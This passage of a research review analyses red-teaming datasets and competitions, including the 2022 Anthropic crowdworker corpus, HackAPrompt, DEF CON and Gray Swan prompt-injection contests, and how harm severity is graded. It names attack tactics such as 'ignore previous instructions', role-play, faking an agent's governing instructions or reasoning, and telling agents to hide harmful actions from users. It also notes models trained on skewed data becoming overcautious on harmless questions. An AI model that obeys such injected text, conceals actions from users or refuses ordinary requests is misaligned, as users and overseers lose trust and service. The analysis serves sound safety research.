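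The sample also includes no attacks on the other ten models, which received 18,141 attacks, or 47% of the corpus. Half the sampled attacks were on the model trained by reinforcement learning, although it received only 15% of the attacks on the two sampled models. If people attacked the two models differently, a tag's share of the sample will differ from its share of the corpus. Workers did not know which model they had and wrote down their plan before each conversation, so their first choice of harm should not have depended on the model, but later choices could have, once they had seen how it responded.

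A sample of 1,000 is also small for finding rare harms. If 39 of the 38,961 attacks, or 0.1%, sought help with a particular crime, even a random sample of the whole corpus would miss all 39 about 37% of the time. The corpus could plausibly contain more than 100 examples of a harm type even if reviewers found none in the sample.

### Clusters in the whole corpus

To map all 38,961 attacks with UMAP, the researchers represented each conversation, including the assistant's replies, as the average of their largest prompted model's internal activations across the text's tokens. They labelled the map by hand.

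A summary that Ganguli and colleagues published in September 2022 lists about 25 distinct labels. Eight of them describe offensive speech:

- racist language
- discriminatory responses
- insults about physical characteristics
- offensive jokes
- profane jokes
- profanity
- offensive language in general
- offensive terms beginning with a given letter

Many of the others involve crimes, such as theft, identity theft, piracy, assault and drug smuggling. Smaller or less expected groups include animal abuse, harmful health information and attempts to draw out misinformation in ways the researchers called clever and subtle.

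The map has no label for self-harm, child abuse or terrorism, although reviewers used tags for all three in the sample. Someone reading only the map could conclude that nobody had tried them. Most likely, these attacks were too few to form a visible group, or they fell inside a group that the researchers named after its majority. The number of labels for offensive speech also doesn't show its share of the attacks, because the people labelling the map decided how finely to divide each region.

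One cluster with a published size contains 916 attacks, or 2.4% of the corpus, in which workers tried to get personally identifiable information such as addresses and identity numbers. The researchers checked some of the replies and found that the model had invented several details, including addresses that did not exist. They couldn't verify others, such as social security numbers.

As a precaution, they ran a pattern-matching filter over the corpus and removed the conversations it caught from the public release. The filter would usually remove conversations in which the model supplied something resembling an address but keep those in which it refused. Success rates by harm type calculated from the public data may therefore make the models look more resistant to privacy attacks than they were.

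### Template attacks and pay per task

Some workers wrote attacks by filling in a template. They asked for an insulting term that started with a particular letter and referred to a particular target, then changed the letter or the target and asked again. The researchers considered this low-quality data because a worker could produce many such attacks without thinking about whether any of them was useful.

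Workers are paid per set, so it makes sense for them to reuse a template. A single template with 10 targets and 26 letters yields 260 attacks, enough for 52 sets of five, which would pay between $390 and $494 on Mechanical Turk. Writing 260 attacks on different subjects would earn the same money for far more work. But on a grid of harm types and tactics, the 260 template attacks would all fall into one cell, hate speech by plain request.

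Ganguli and colleagues did not report how many attacks came from templates, but described many of these attacks as redundant. One group, "offensive terms starting with given letter", was large enough to get its own label on the map. Such attacks would naturally be tagged as hate speech or discrimination, so they may account for part of those tags' lead in the sample. If so, the ranking of harms reflects how the researchers paid people as well as which harms came to mind.

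Researchers could check part of this with the public data, which list an anonymous worker ID and the platform for each attack. They could count the templates and compare workers paid by the set with those paid by the hour. The comparison would be weak, though, because only 17 workers came from Upwork, and they may have differed from the others in more than their pay.

### What the researchers knew was missing

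Ganguli and colleagues named two omissions they could identify without classifying the attacks. The first was requests for malicious code, which they thought domain experts might have tried. They could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but they preferred to say less to encourage creativity, and wrote that they did not know the right balance between specific instructions and creative freedom.

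The second was role-play. In informal tests of their own models, Anthropic staff found that the model trained by reinforcement learning would produce harmful and offensive output when asked to play a malevolent character. The crowdworkers' corpus contained no such attacks.

For anyone using the corpus to compare models, the omission of role-play is more troubling than the omission of code. Among the 52-billion-parameter models, the one trained by reinforcement learning had one of the two best harmlessness scores under attack. But those scores came from conversations in which nobody had used role-play, which the staff already knew would work on that model. Some of its apparent resistance could therefore have come from the limited range of tactics the crowdworkers tried. A fuller tagging of the corpus with the same 20 tags would not have revealed the gap, because none of them records the tactic.

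The researchers did not describe how they determined that nearly 39,000 conversations contained neither kind of attack. The claim about code is probably correct, because requests for programs tend to use recognisable words. Role-play takes many forms, so the researchers could have missed a few mild attempts.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they neither found copyright and trademark problems nor considered them as a category, though specialists who tested the image generator DALL·E 2 reported them. Some of that difference comes from the product, since a picture can reproduce a logo or an artist's work directly. The researchers also acknowledged that they tested only a chat assistant and left out other uses of language models, such as recommendation, autocomplete and text classification.

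### How far the findings extend

The corpus is good evidence of what this group tried under these instructions and this pay. Untrained workers, left to choose, attempted a fairly wide range of harms, from cheating to animal abuse. The corpus is much weaker evidence of how rare a harm is, because only a small sample was tagged, and weaker still for harms that nobody tagged.

It is also unclear how much a larger corpus increased the diversity of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that their attacks were more diverse than those in the Facebook chatbot corpus, which is less than a sixth of the size, and attributed at least part of the difference to having collected more data. They did not measure the difference. Cluster counts from later studies of the Anthropic corpus can't confirm or contradict the ranking of harm types either, because they depend heavily on the method.

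The age of the models also limits the findings. The researchers finished collecting data in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few crowdworkers would have had much experience with a capable chatbot. People can only ask for harms they think a system could produce. Workers who now use AI systems to write software might well think of malicious code without a hint. It is harder to predict whether they would still turn first to prejudice and insults, because newer models refuse many crude requests, and a worker may respond to refusals by changing the subject as well as the tactic. A researcher could test this by giving new workers the 2022 instructions and a current model.

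Choices made for one dataset can also carry over to later ones. The practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed often built new red-teaming datasets from existing ones. Those who did tended to inherit the original's definitions and harm categories, and with them the same notion of diversity. A harm left out of the original dataset can then stay missing from all the data derived from it.

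Starting from scratch does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which harms to include. One practitioner wanted a dataset of attacks about social stigmas. His team collected candidate stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner fixed 22 categories of safety and bias risk before any red-teaming began. In both cases the developers narrowed the range of harms before anyone wrote an attack, whereas in the Anthropic corpus the crowdworkers did most of the narrowing.

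## Tactics in public red-teaming competitions

Public competitions provide better evidence about tactics than the crowdworker corpora, which are evidence of the harms people choose when nobody assigns one. An organiser sets a goal, such as making a chatbot reveal a hidden word, and hundreds or thousands of people pursue it for prizes and leaderboard places. Because everyone has the same goal, their attacks differ mainly in method. The harm types in a competition corpus mostly come from the organiser's list, so they are weak evidence of what entrants would have chosen themselves.

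### Two events in 2023

HackAPrompt drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries, who wrote more than 600,000 prompts. Each of its ten challenges gave a language model an ordinary job, such as translation, and asked entrants to make it print a fixed phrase or a hidden key instead. The organisers, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, explain in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) that a program could check whether entrants had met these goals and that nobody had to generate truly harmful text.

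The competition also led to a taxonomy of 29 techniques. It collects techniques from earlier research, merges the duplicates, adds new ones from the competition and splits each into its component parts. The total therefore reflects the literature as well as the entrants' behaviour.

The organisers had GPT-4 classify 1,000 prompts by technique. Almost every prompt used plain instructions, alone or combined with other techniques. The paper is inconsistent about the second most common technique, which is telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions according to the text, but context continuation according to a chart caption. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 75% of the time, so the order would be uncertain anyway.

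The prizes affected which models people attacked. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, partly because it was the default on the practice page, but it received 10% of the 560,161 prompts that people tried there. ChatGPT, where a success earned double points, received 49%, and FlanT5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize, received 41%.

The scoring rule also influenced the tactics. A successful prompt earned

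points = difficulty × (100,000 − length in tokens)

with the result doubled for ChatGPT. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. ChatGPT often printed the required phrase and then kept writing, which didn't count as a success. One team found that padding a prompt with thousands of tokens left the model no room to continue. Under the formula, 4,000 extra tokens cost 4% of the points, a small price for a doubled score. Prompt lengths jumped during the competition, which the organisers attribute to this tactic, and fell near the deadline as entrants trimmed their prompts. The tactic was new to the organisers, but it solved a problem created largely by the rules. Someone who wanted harmful text from a chatbot would rarely mind a few extra sentences.

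In August 2023, visitors to the hacking conference DEF CON attacked eight models in an event with 21 set tasks. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for judging, and the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but these counts give 42.3%.

By the entropy measure described earlier, the conversations were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 18 of the 21 tasks. That is a high score, but it only measures variety among tasks the organisers had written. Six tasks had "misinformation" in the title and accounted for 22.5% of the conversations. Two tasks about stereotypes and the worth of demographic groups accounted for 8.5%, whereas prejudice and insults were among the most common subjects in the crowdworker corpora. No task mentioned self-harm,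 terrorism or malicious code. Those subjects could come up most easily in two tasks that asked for any harmful response, which together accounted for 7.6%.

Participants still preferred some items on the list to others. Extracting a hidden credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations, while showing that a model treated majority and minority groups inconsistently attracted 191. Time may be part of the reason, because participants had fifty minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, and demonstrating an inconsistency takes at least two answers to compare.

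The organisers' instructions steered participants' tactics as well as their topics. In two tasks the organisers prohibited prompt injection, in a third they asked participants to replicate a known injection, and in a fourth they banned the techniques listed on a handout.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report. The most successful tactics were asking the model to play a role, asking for a story, and speaking with authority on a subject, all of which were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Ganguli and colleagues had found no role-play in the Anthropic corpus a year before the challenge. The summary ranks tactics by success but does not give their frequency. Some of the eight models had little safety training while others had extra safety filters, so a tactic's success depended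 partly on which model it was used on.

### How much entrants repeat themselves

Teams in a 2024 contest tried to extract a secret from a defended chatbot. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) measures repetition in the resulting corpus of roughly 137,000 conversations from 65 teams. Only 30% of the opening messages were distinct, and the first 20 characters were distinct in only 4.6%. The second figure probably overstates the repetition because unrelated messages can start the same way, and the first may too because conversations with identical opening messages can diverge later. Even so, teams evidently reused much of their text.

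In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI ran a much larger contest with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Participants attacked AI agents, which use tools such as databases and shopping sites on a user's behalf. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Each of the 44 scenarios named a harmful behaviour to provoke in one of 22 models, and the organisers released new behaviours in four weekly waves.

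The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to achieve a break. The organisers hoped that several leaderboards would encourage varied tactics and attract people of different skill levels. But prizes for quantity also reward anyone who adapts a working attack to the next scenario.

Zou and colleagues describe three common tactics. Entrants wrote fake replacements for the agent's governing instructions, inserted fake reasoning that appeared to approve the request, or pretended a new session had begun. Variants of the first tactic worked against every model and every behaviour. When the researchers mapped the successful attacks on a single behaviour, the clusters roughly matched tactics like these.

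They also looked for attacks that entrants had reused across different goals. They embedded every successful single-turn attack, linked any two that targeted different behaviours and had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and counted each connected group as a cluster. Most attacks were specific to one behaviour and model, but a sizeable minority worked on others with minimal changes. One template, in which only the harmful request needed replacing, succeeded for 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. This analysis does not measure how many tactics entrants tried, because it leaves out unsuccessful attacks, which were the great majority.

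### The 2026 indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan AI's next large analysis, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers both failed and successful attempts from a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios an agent used tools, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario put the agent partway through a harmless job, such as checking a user's email. The entrant controlled one piece of material the agent would read, such as a message or a code comment. An attack generally succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal the attack. Four scenarios belonged to a pilot round, which the organisers left out of the reported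 results.

Entrants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for a verdict, and they submitted 67,634, about a quarter of their attempts. The organisers removed only exact duplicates that targeted the same model and scenario, so the total still includes near-copies.

### From 150,000 tags to 27 tactics

Dziemian and colleagues built their list of tactics from the attacks themselves, in five steps:

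1. A language model read each submission and described up to eight tactics in it, which produced more than 150,000 tags.
2. The researchers embedded the tag descriptions and grouped them with k-means into nearly 1,000 clusters.
3. They drew ten tags at random from each cluster, and a language model wrote a name and description for the cluster from those ten.
4. A second, larger model condensed the nearly 1,000 descriptions into a short list, which the researchers inspected and settled at 27 tactics.
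5. They assigned the 27 tactics back to all the attempts, an average of four per attempt.

Rare tactics could disappear at the third step. Clusters averaged about 150 tags. If three of a cluster's tags described an unusual tactic, a random sample of ten would miss all three about 81% of the time. The condensing step could also merge distinct tactics, so 27 is not a count of every method entrants invented.

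This table gives the five most common tactics, the most successful one and the two rarest. The shares add up to more than 100% because attempts usually combined several tactics.

| Tactic | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing that the action is justified | 138,511 | 51% | 3.5% |
| Telling the agent to hide the action | 119,485 | 44% | 3.0% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 41% | 3.4% |
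| Embedding the request in legitimate-looking material | 103,305 | 38% | 3.4% |
| Faking the agent's governing instructions | 81,879 | 30% | 3.6% |
| Faking the agent's reasoning | 13,878 | 5% | 4.3% |
| Switching languages | 1,550 | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Appealing to emotion | 1,152 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The five most common tactics account for 51% of assignments. The effective number of tactics across the whole list is 17.6, so the contest's entrants used a fairly varied set of tactics. Whole attacks could still be much alike, since each time an entrant reuses a template that combines four tactics, the counts for those same four tactics go up.

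The second row also reflects the rules. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's reply concealed it, so telling the agent to keep quiet was an obvious step. A contest without that requirement would probably have produced fewer attacks with that instruction.

A tactic's popularity had little to do with its success. Faking the agent's reasoning worked best but appeared in only 5% of attempts. Of the 27 tactics, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, and most attempts combined several tactics, so the differences are hard to attribute to any one of them. The most successful tactics also differed between tool use, coding and computer use, and only one ranked in the top three in more than one setting. Language switching may be rare because it failed, because few entrants thought of it, or because few were comfortable in a second language, but the data can't distinguish between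 these explanations.

### One template in 21 scenarios

The researchers then searched for families of near-identical successful attacks. They embedded the attacks, linked any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and kept the connected groups that spanned at least three scenarios, which left five families.

The largest family contained 63 attacks that presented the exchange to the agent as a simulation. With only minimal differences in wording, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The mean similarity within the family was 0.92, so the attacks were similar across the whole family, not just between neighbors in a chain.

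One participant wrote all 63 attacks in one of the five families. Three other families also came from one participant each, while nine people wrote the 19 attacks in the remaining family. The 63 attacks count as 63 successes on a leaderboard, but they are closer to one method.

The researchers describe linking attacks across their benchmark, a selection of 2,679 successful attacks with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. If they searched only that selection, the full corpus could contain more copies from this family.

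### What the cumulative curve counts

Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's running total of successful attacks against the number of attempts. The lines are roughly straight, so the success rate stayed about the same throughout. If the models had only a few weaknesses and each could be exploited only once, the lines would have flattened. The steady rate supports the researchers' conclusion that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack.

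The cumulative number of successful attacks can rise steadily even when entrants have stopped discovering new tactics. Suppose two contests each collect 10,000 attempts and 300 successes, spread evenly over time. In the first, every success uses a different method. In the second, one entrant finds a template on the first morning and everyone else adapts it. The two curves would look the same, because each success raises the curve by the same amount whether or not its method is new.

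Some details of the 2026 curves suggest that entrants reused tactics. The curves for several models steepened between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and the researchers suggest that entrants had found an effective tactic and applied it repeatedly. They link sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of templates that worked widely. The contest also introduced scenarios in waves, so entrants could succeed again with an old method on each new scenario.

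The list of 27 tactics is too coarse for a useful discovery curve, which would plot the number of distinct tactics seen against the number of attempts. Even the rarest tactic, the appeal to emotion, appeared in 0.42% of attempts. If attempts had arrived in random order, there would have been about a 99% chance of seeing it within the first 1,000. The curve would then be almost flat for the remaining 270,000 attempts, however inventive the entrants were within each tactic. A more useful curve would use something closer to the nearly 1,000 original clusters and count each family of near-copies once.

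Outsiders can't easily draw that curve because the organisers published only 95 attacks, each of which had worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models. They gave the full data to the UK and US government AI institutes, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models.

### How rules and targets affect variety

Entrants can choose their own methods when a competition sets a fixed goal and judges only the result. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran an 11-challenge contest with 217 active players. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that some teams solved the final challenge without using a feature the designers had built into the scenario. The judges accepted these solutions.

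But a fixed goal also gives people a reason to stop once they reach it. Each challenge in that contest had one flag, a piece of hidden text that proved a team had solved it, and teams gained nothing by finding a second way to solve it. The median active player solved 10 of the 11 challenges. Bozdemir and colleagues say that familiar tactics, especially encoding or reformatting a request, remained highly effective, but they publish counts only of solved challenges, not of tactics.

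Leaderboards that count successes encourage entrants to reuse attacks, much as pay per set encouraged crowdworkers to fill in templates. The 2025 agent contest added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on it. One likely reason is that entrants already had weeks of tested attacks by then. A later section covers experiments on copying that separate the effect of seeing a successful example from the effect of prizes.

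Attacks can also lack variety because the target is weak, not only because the attackers are unimaginative. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published early results from its 2026 multilingual contest in *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). One comparison covers attempts to extract protected information in English and Khmer. Success took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but in Khmer a simple question worked immediately. A corpus of the Khmer attacks would look very uniform, but only because the first thing people tried had worked. This is a single comparison, and IMDA plans to publish its detailed findings later in 2026.

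Organisers can also leave the goal open. At DEF CON in 2024, participants examined the open model OLMo and could report any unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented purpose. *To Err is AI* (2024) records 495 participants, who wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The previous year's event had 4.5 times as many people and 32 times as many submissions. The drop suggests that organisers get fewer submissions when they stop setting tasks, but it is weak evidence about variety, because a written report takes longer than a submitted conversation and describes a flaw instead of a single exchange.

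### What the organisers could not correct for

The 2026 organisers controlled some sources of bias. They gave the models random anonymous names for each participant, so nobody could pick out a famous model by its label, and the default choice was effectively random. Most models drew between 130 and 160 participants. Participation was less even in HackAPrompt, which offered a bonus for one model and a separate prize for another.

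Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge several remaining problems. Participants could switch between models and scenarios at will, so effort was uneven, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could also refine an attack on one model and then use it on another, which may make attacks seem to transfer more easily than if people had developed them independently.

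Repeated attempts by the same person are the most serious problem for measuring diversity. Some participants may have used a single tactic many times, which would raise that tactic's count and pull its success rate towards their own. The researchers write that they didn't know the right way to remove such repeats, so they left them in. Counting each participant once per tactic would limit the influence of the most active people, but would also discard real differences between one person's attacks. Publishing both counts would at least show how much the ranking of tactics depends on the counting method.

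The researchers tested most attacks only once, although the same attack on the same model can succeed one time and fail the next. Some tactics therefore probably look weaker or stronger than they are, particularly rare ones such as the appeal to emotion, whose rate is based on about 18 successes. Entrants also had only one turn to influence the agent and could see the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers usually can't. The contest therefore provides little evidence about tactics that build up over several turns, and none about how attackers would gather the information that the organisers supplied.

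## How severe the harms elicited by crowdworkers are

The evidence that crowdworkers mostly elicit mild harms from models is weaker than it looks, because it tends to mix up how serious the topic is, how harmful the model's output is, and whether the red-teamer considered the attack a success. Insults and prejudice are among the most common subjects in the crowdworker corpora, but that describes only the topics of the attacks.

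Severity concerns only the output and the damage it could do, not the topic or whether the attack succeeded. A worker who asks for bomb-making instructions may record a complete success on a grave topic after getting a confident answer that would help nobody build a bomb. A worker who asks for a crude joke and gets one has also succeeded, but on a trivial topic.

Automated graders also mistake a harmful topic for harmful output. When Wan and colleagues compared evaluators, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 replies from one model that their human annotator had not counted as successful attacks. Of these, 32 contained refusal wording, mostly in answer to requests about bombs or other weapons. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that labels each finding from "Critical" down to "Info" based on the category of the request and a score for how completely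 the model complied. A made-up recipe for a nerve agent could therefore be labeled "Critical".

Any success rate based on graded harm also depends on how much harm counts as a success, and the rate alone doesn't show that cutoff. One of the automated judges that Wan and colleagues tested scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

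### Self-rated success in the 2022 corpus

Workers' ratings of their own attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' study clustered at 0 and 4, the two ends of the scale, with more at 0. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, or roughly 13,600 of 38,961, so by their own judgment most attacks produced little harm. The ratings don't show how severe the harm from successful attacks was, since a worker could give a 4 for eliciting either a slur or usable help with a crime.

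Other people often disagreed with these ratings. Three reviewers re-rated each of the 1,000 sampled attacks, and the researchers measured agreement among the four raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success. Part of the increase comes from how kappa is calculated, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing as much as a 0 and a 4.

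If 35% of attacks count as successes, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about 77% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. Leaving out the worker who wrote the attack raised the kappa for yes-or-no ratings to 0.55, so workers may have judged their own attacks a little differently than other raters did.

The researchers tried to collect something closer to severity by asking workers how harmful the replies were and how far someone could act on them. They saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them.

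### What the harmlessness scores measure

Ganguli and colleagues scored the harmlessness of replies with a preference model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would choose. They trained it on the workers' choices between replies. A lower score means a more harmful reply.

The distribution of each conversation's lowest score was centred around zero, with a long tail on the harmful side. The researchers took this shape as a sign that workers were good at eliciting harmful replies. Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning improved the average score, but models using either method still produced many harmful replies in the tail.

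The tail is hard to translate into real-world damage. Preference models usually follow a formula that Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) set out in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which presents a later safety dataset. Applied to harmlessness, it reads:

probability that people judge reply A less harmful than reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score B − score A))

If reply A scores two points better than reply B, people would pick A as the less harmful reply about 88% of the time. Adding ten to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so zero does not mark the border between harmless and harmful. The size of a gap shows how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much worse one reply is. Workers would nearly always rate a vicious slur as worse than a polite refusal, which produces a large gap. They might split evenly between two sets of chemical instructions, only one of which works,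 and the gap would be close to zero.

Low harmlessness scores tended to go with high self-ratings, although scores varied widely at every rating level. This is weak confirmation, because the workers supplied both the ratings and the choices that trained the preference model. Anthropic also trained that model to predict helpfulness, so the score doesn't measure harm alone.

An audit of a related Anthropic dataset shows that choosing the less harmful of two replies reveals little about how harmful either one is. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. By their labels, 43.7% were still harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons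 or explained why the request was harmful. The requests covered topics from farts and alphabet soup to bestiality and violent crime, and the dataset has no labels for their severity.

### How researchers grade severity

Grading severity directly requires a scale with defined levels. The table shows the ends of three scales that researchers have applied to model replies.

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level |
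|---|---|---|
| Van Doren and Ford, five levels | No harm or negative impact | Severe harm, possibly irreversible |
| Ji and colleagues, three levels | Brief, minor effects on individuals, who recover without outside help | Widespread, lasting harm to groups that takes national or international resources to repair |
| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, four levels | The worst case is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely | The worst case is grave, or moderate to grave harm is likely |

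The first scale comes from Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, a study at the data company Appen. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI study of safety training, uses the third scale, the only one that accounts for likelihood. A language model applies this scale to replies already judged unsafe.

The same reply can get different grades on these scales. Working instructions for a small bomb would probably get the top grade from Van Doren and Ford's annotators but only the middle one from Ji and colleagues, who reserve "severe" mostly for harm to whole groups. The highest level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Almost any single chatbot reply would rank far below that. A claim that crowdworkers elicit mostly low-severity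 harm should therefore specify the scale used.

Raters may be unable to apply even a clear scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people without technical knowledge may rate the danger of text on nuclear reactors or software exploits without having a real opinion about it. Its evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of harm ratings from annotators in the United States, where differently worded prompts with the same dangerous content received ratings 100 points apart. Those annotators rated prompts, so the effect may not be the same size for replies. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem when labelling replies. An annotator who can program can tell whether a code snippet would work, but may accept an invented historical claim about an unfamiliar country.

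One way around this problem is to grade what a system did instead of what it wrote. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded the recorded actions of tool-using agents on seven levels, based on whether an action was reversible, reached another party, or expanded the agent's privileges. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let data leak to another party through a tool it did not filter. Chat replies leave no record of actions to grade, and their consequences depend on what the reader does next.

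### Human-written attacks with severity ratings

The Appen team's corpus comes closest to measuring severity directly. Its 26 experienced red-teamers wrote 726 attacks: 334 on illegal activity, 256 on unethical behaviour and 136 on disinformation. Van Doren and Ford had 17 other annotators rate four models' replies without knowing which model wrote each, and told them to consider the possible real-world impact. Agreement was high, at about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) then repeated the attacks on newer models, bringing the total to 82,256 ratings.

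Between 50% and 60% of attacks succeeded on Pixtral Large, about 34% on Qwen Omni, 27% on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack counted as successful if the model produced any harmful content, so a mildly harmful reply counted as much as an extremely harmful one. A separate statistical model used all five harm levels and ranked the Pixtral models as most harmful and the Claude models as least harmful in both generations.

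The figures for the older models are less certain. Van Doren and Ford reported a 19% success rate for GPT-4o, while Ford and colleagues give 4% to 7% for the same phase. Van Doren and Ford's figures are probably right, because they fit the changes between generations that Ford and colleagues report, such as an 8-point rise for the GPT models.

Refusals also complicate the ratings, because annotators gave them the same lowest rating as harmless answers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, so changes in the ratings partly reflect how often a model engaged with the request.

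Professionals wrote these attacks on assigned subjects, so the ratings don't measure how severe the results are when untrained people choose their own subjects. The larger dataset from Ji and colleagues doesn't measure this either. Language models wrote at least 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts, and the researchers gave the models the severity rules and asked for prompts ranging from minor to severe harm. The mix of severities is partly a result of that request.

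Wei and colleagues classed 21 of 47 validated vulnerabilities as high-severity, but an automated system, rather than crowdworkers, found them in six categories the researchers chose.

Classifiers can grade the severity of harms in the older crowdworker corpora, but they are error-prone. Ji and colleagues trained one on their severity labels, and it correctly identified 64% of the severe cases and 47% of the minor ones.

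### Why crowdworkers' results may lean mild

Several features of the 2022 Anthropic study probably reduced the severity of the harms that crowdworkers elicited. One was payment per set, under which a crude insult earned as much as a carefully developed attack about a dangerous subject. Trust and safety professionals had advised the researchers to pay for time instead of quotas. The researchers did so for the reviewers, but they still paid the Mechanical Turk workers, who made up 95% of the red-teamers, per set.

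Telling crowdworkers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance probably also steered them away from some of the most serious subjects. A developer who wants those subjects tested needs people who have agreed to work on them and have proper support.

Workers could also recognise some harms more easily than others. A racist joke is obviously offensive, but a medical answer may be dangerous because of what it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI advice on clinical cases, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most were failures to recommend an appropriate action. Workers asked to make an assistant say something bad have little reason to look for a missing recommendation.

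Workers' lack of expertise makes the problem worse. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers could judge answers to questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. A worker who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one may rate useless text as a success, which makes the harm look more severe than it is. The worker may also abandon an approach just as it begins to produce dangerous detail, and so elicit less severe harm. A later section covers whether experts elicit more severe harms.

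The models also limited the damage. In one published conversation, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept helping with a harmful request before finally refusing, but the information it gave was made up. A more capable model might have answered the same request correctly.

These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The researchers did not randomly assign pay or vary the instructions on risk tolerance, so nobody can tell from the corpus how much each contributed.

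### What remains unmeasured

The evidence for a skew is better for the topics of attacks than for the outputs they elicited. Reviewers of the Anthropic corpus tagged child abuse, self-harm and terrorism less often than hate speech, though violence was among the five most common tags. The severity of the outputs from successful attacks is largely unknown because the researchers never published severity grades for them.

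Specialists could settle much of this by grading a random sample of 300 self-rated successes on a scale with concrete examples at each level. If 15 were severe, the true share among all successes would probably be between about 3% and 8%, or roughly 400 to 1,100 attacks. That would confirm that severe results were a small minority, but also show that the corpus contained hundreds of them.

### Why frequent minor harms matter

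Red-team attacks that mostly elicit mild harms can still be useful, because these harms may occur much more often than severe ones. Suppose a model insults its user in one conversation in 1,000 and gives usable help with a serious crime in one in 10 million. Over 100 million conversations, it would produce 100,000 insults and 10 dangerous answers. A developer may reasonably care more about the dangerous answers, but shouldn't ignore the insults.

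Rare problems in ordinary use also affect many people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that 0.076% of the real conversations with language models it examined had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include 76,000 with that potential. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a practical way for developers to consider both kinds of harm, which is to list the possible effects on users by severity for each area of harm, as Microsoft's red-team guidelines do.

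Insults are frequent enough to justify testing for them, but not collecting thousands of copies of the same one. Training on an unbalanced corpus can also cause harm. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming half of Anthropic's data than in the half about ordinary help. Models trained on the data became overcautious about harmless questions, to a degree that depended on which demographic group the question mentioned.

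## Harms that red-teamers miss, compared with failures in real use

A developer can look for harms that red-teamers miss by comparing their attacks with conversations in which ordinary users had problems. The most direct comparison comes from *STAR*, the 2024 Google DeepMind study cited earlier as an example of clustering.

### How STAR assigned its attacks

In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. All of them lived in the United States. They were paid for their time, so they earned no more by rushing. Their conversations averaged about 16 turns, while attacks in the 2022 Anthropic corpus usually lasted one to four.

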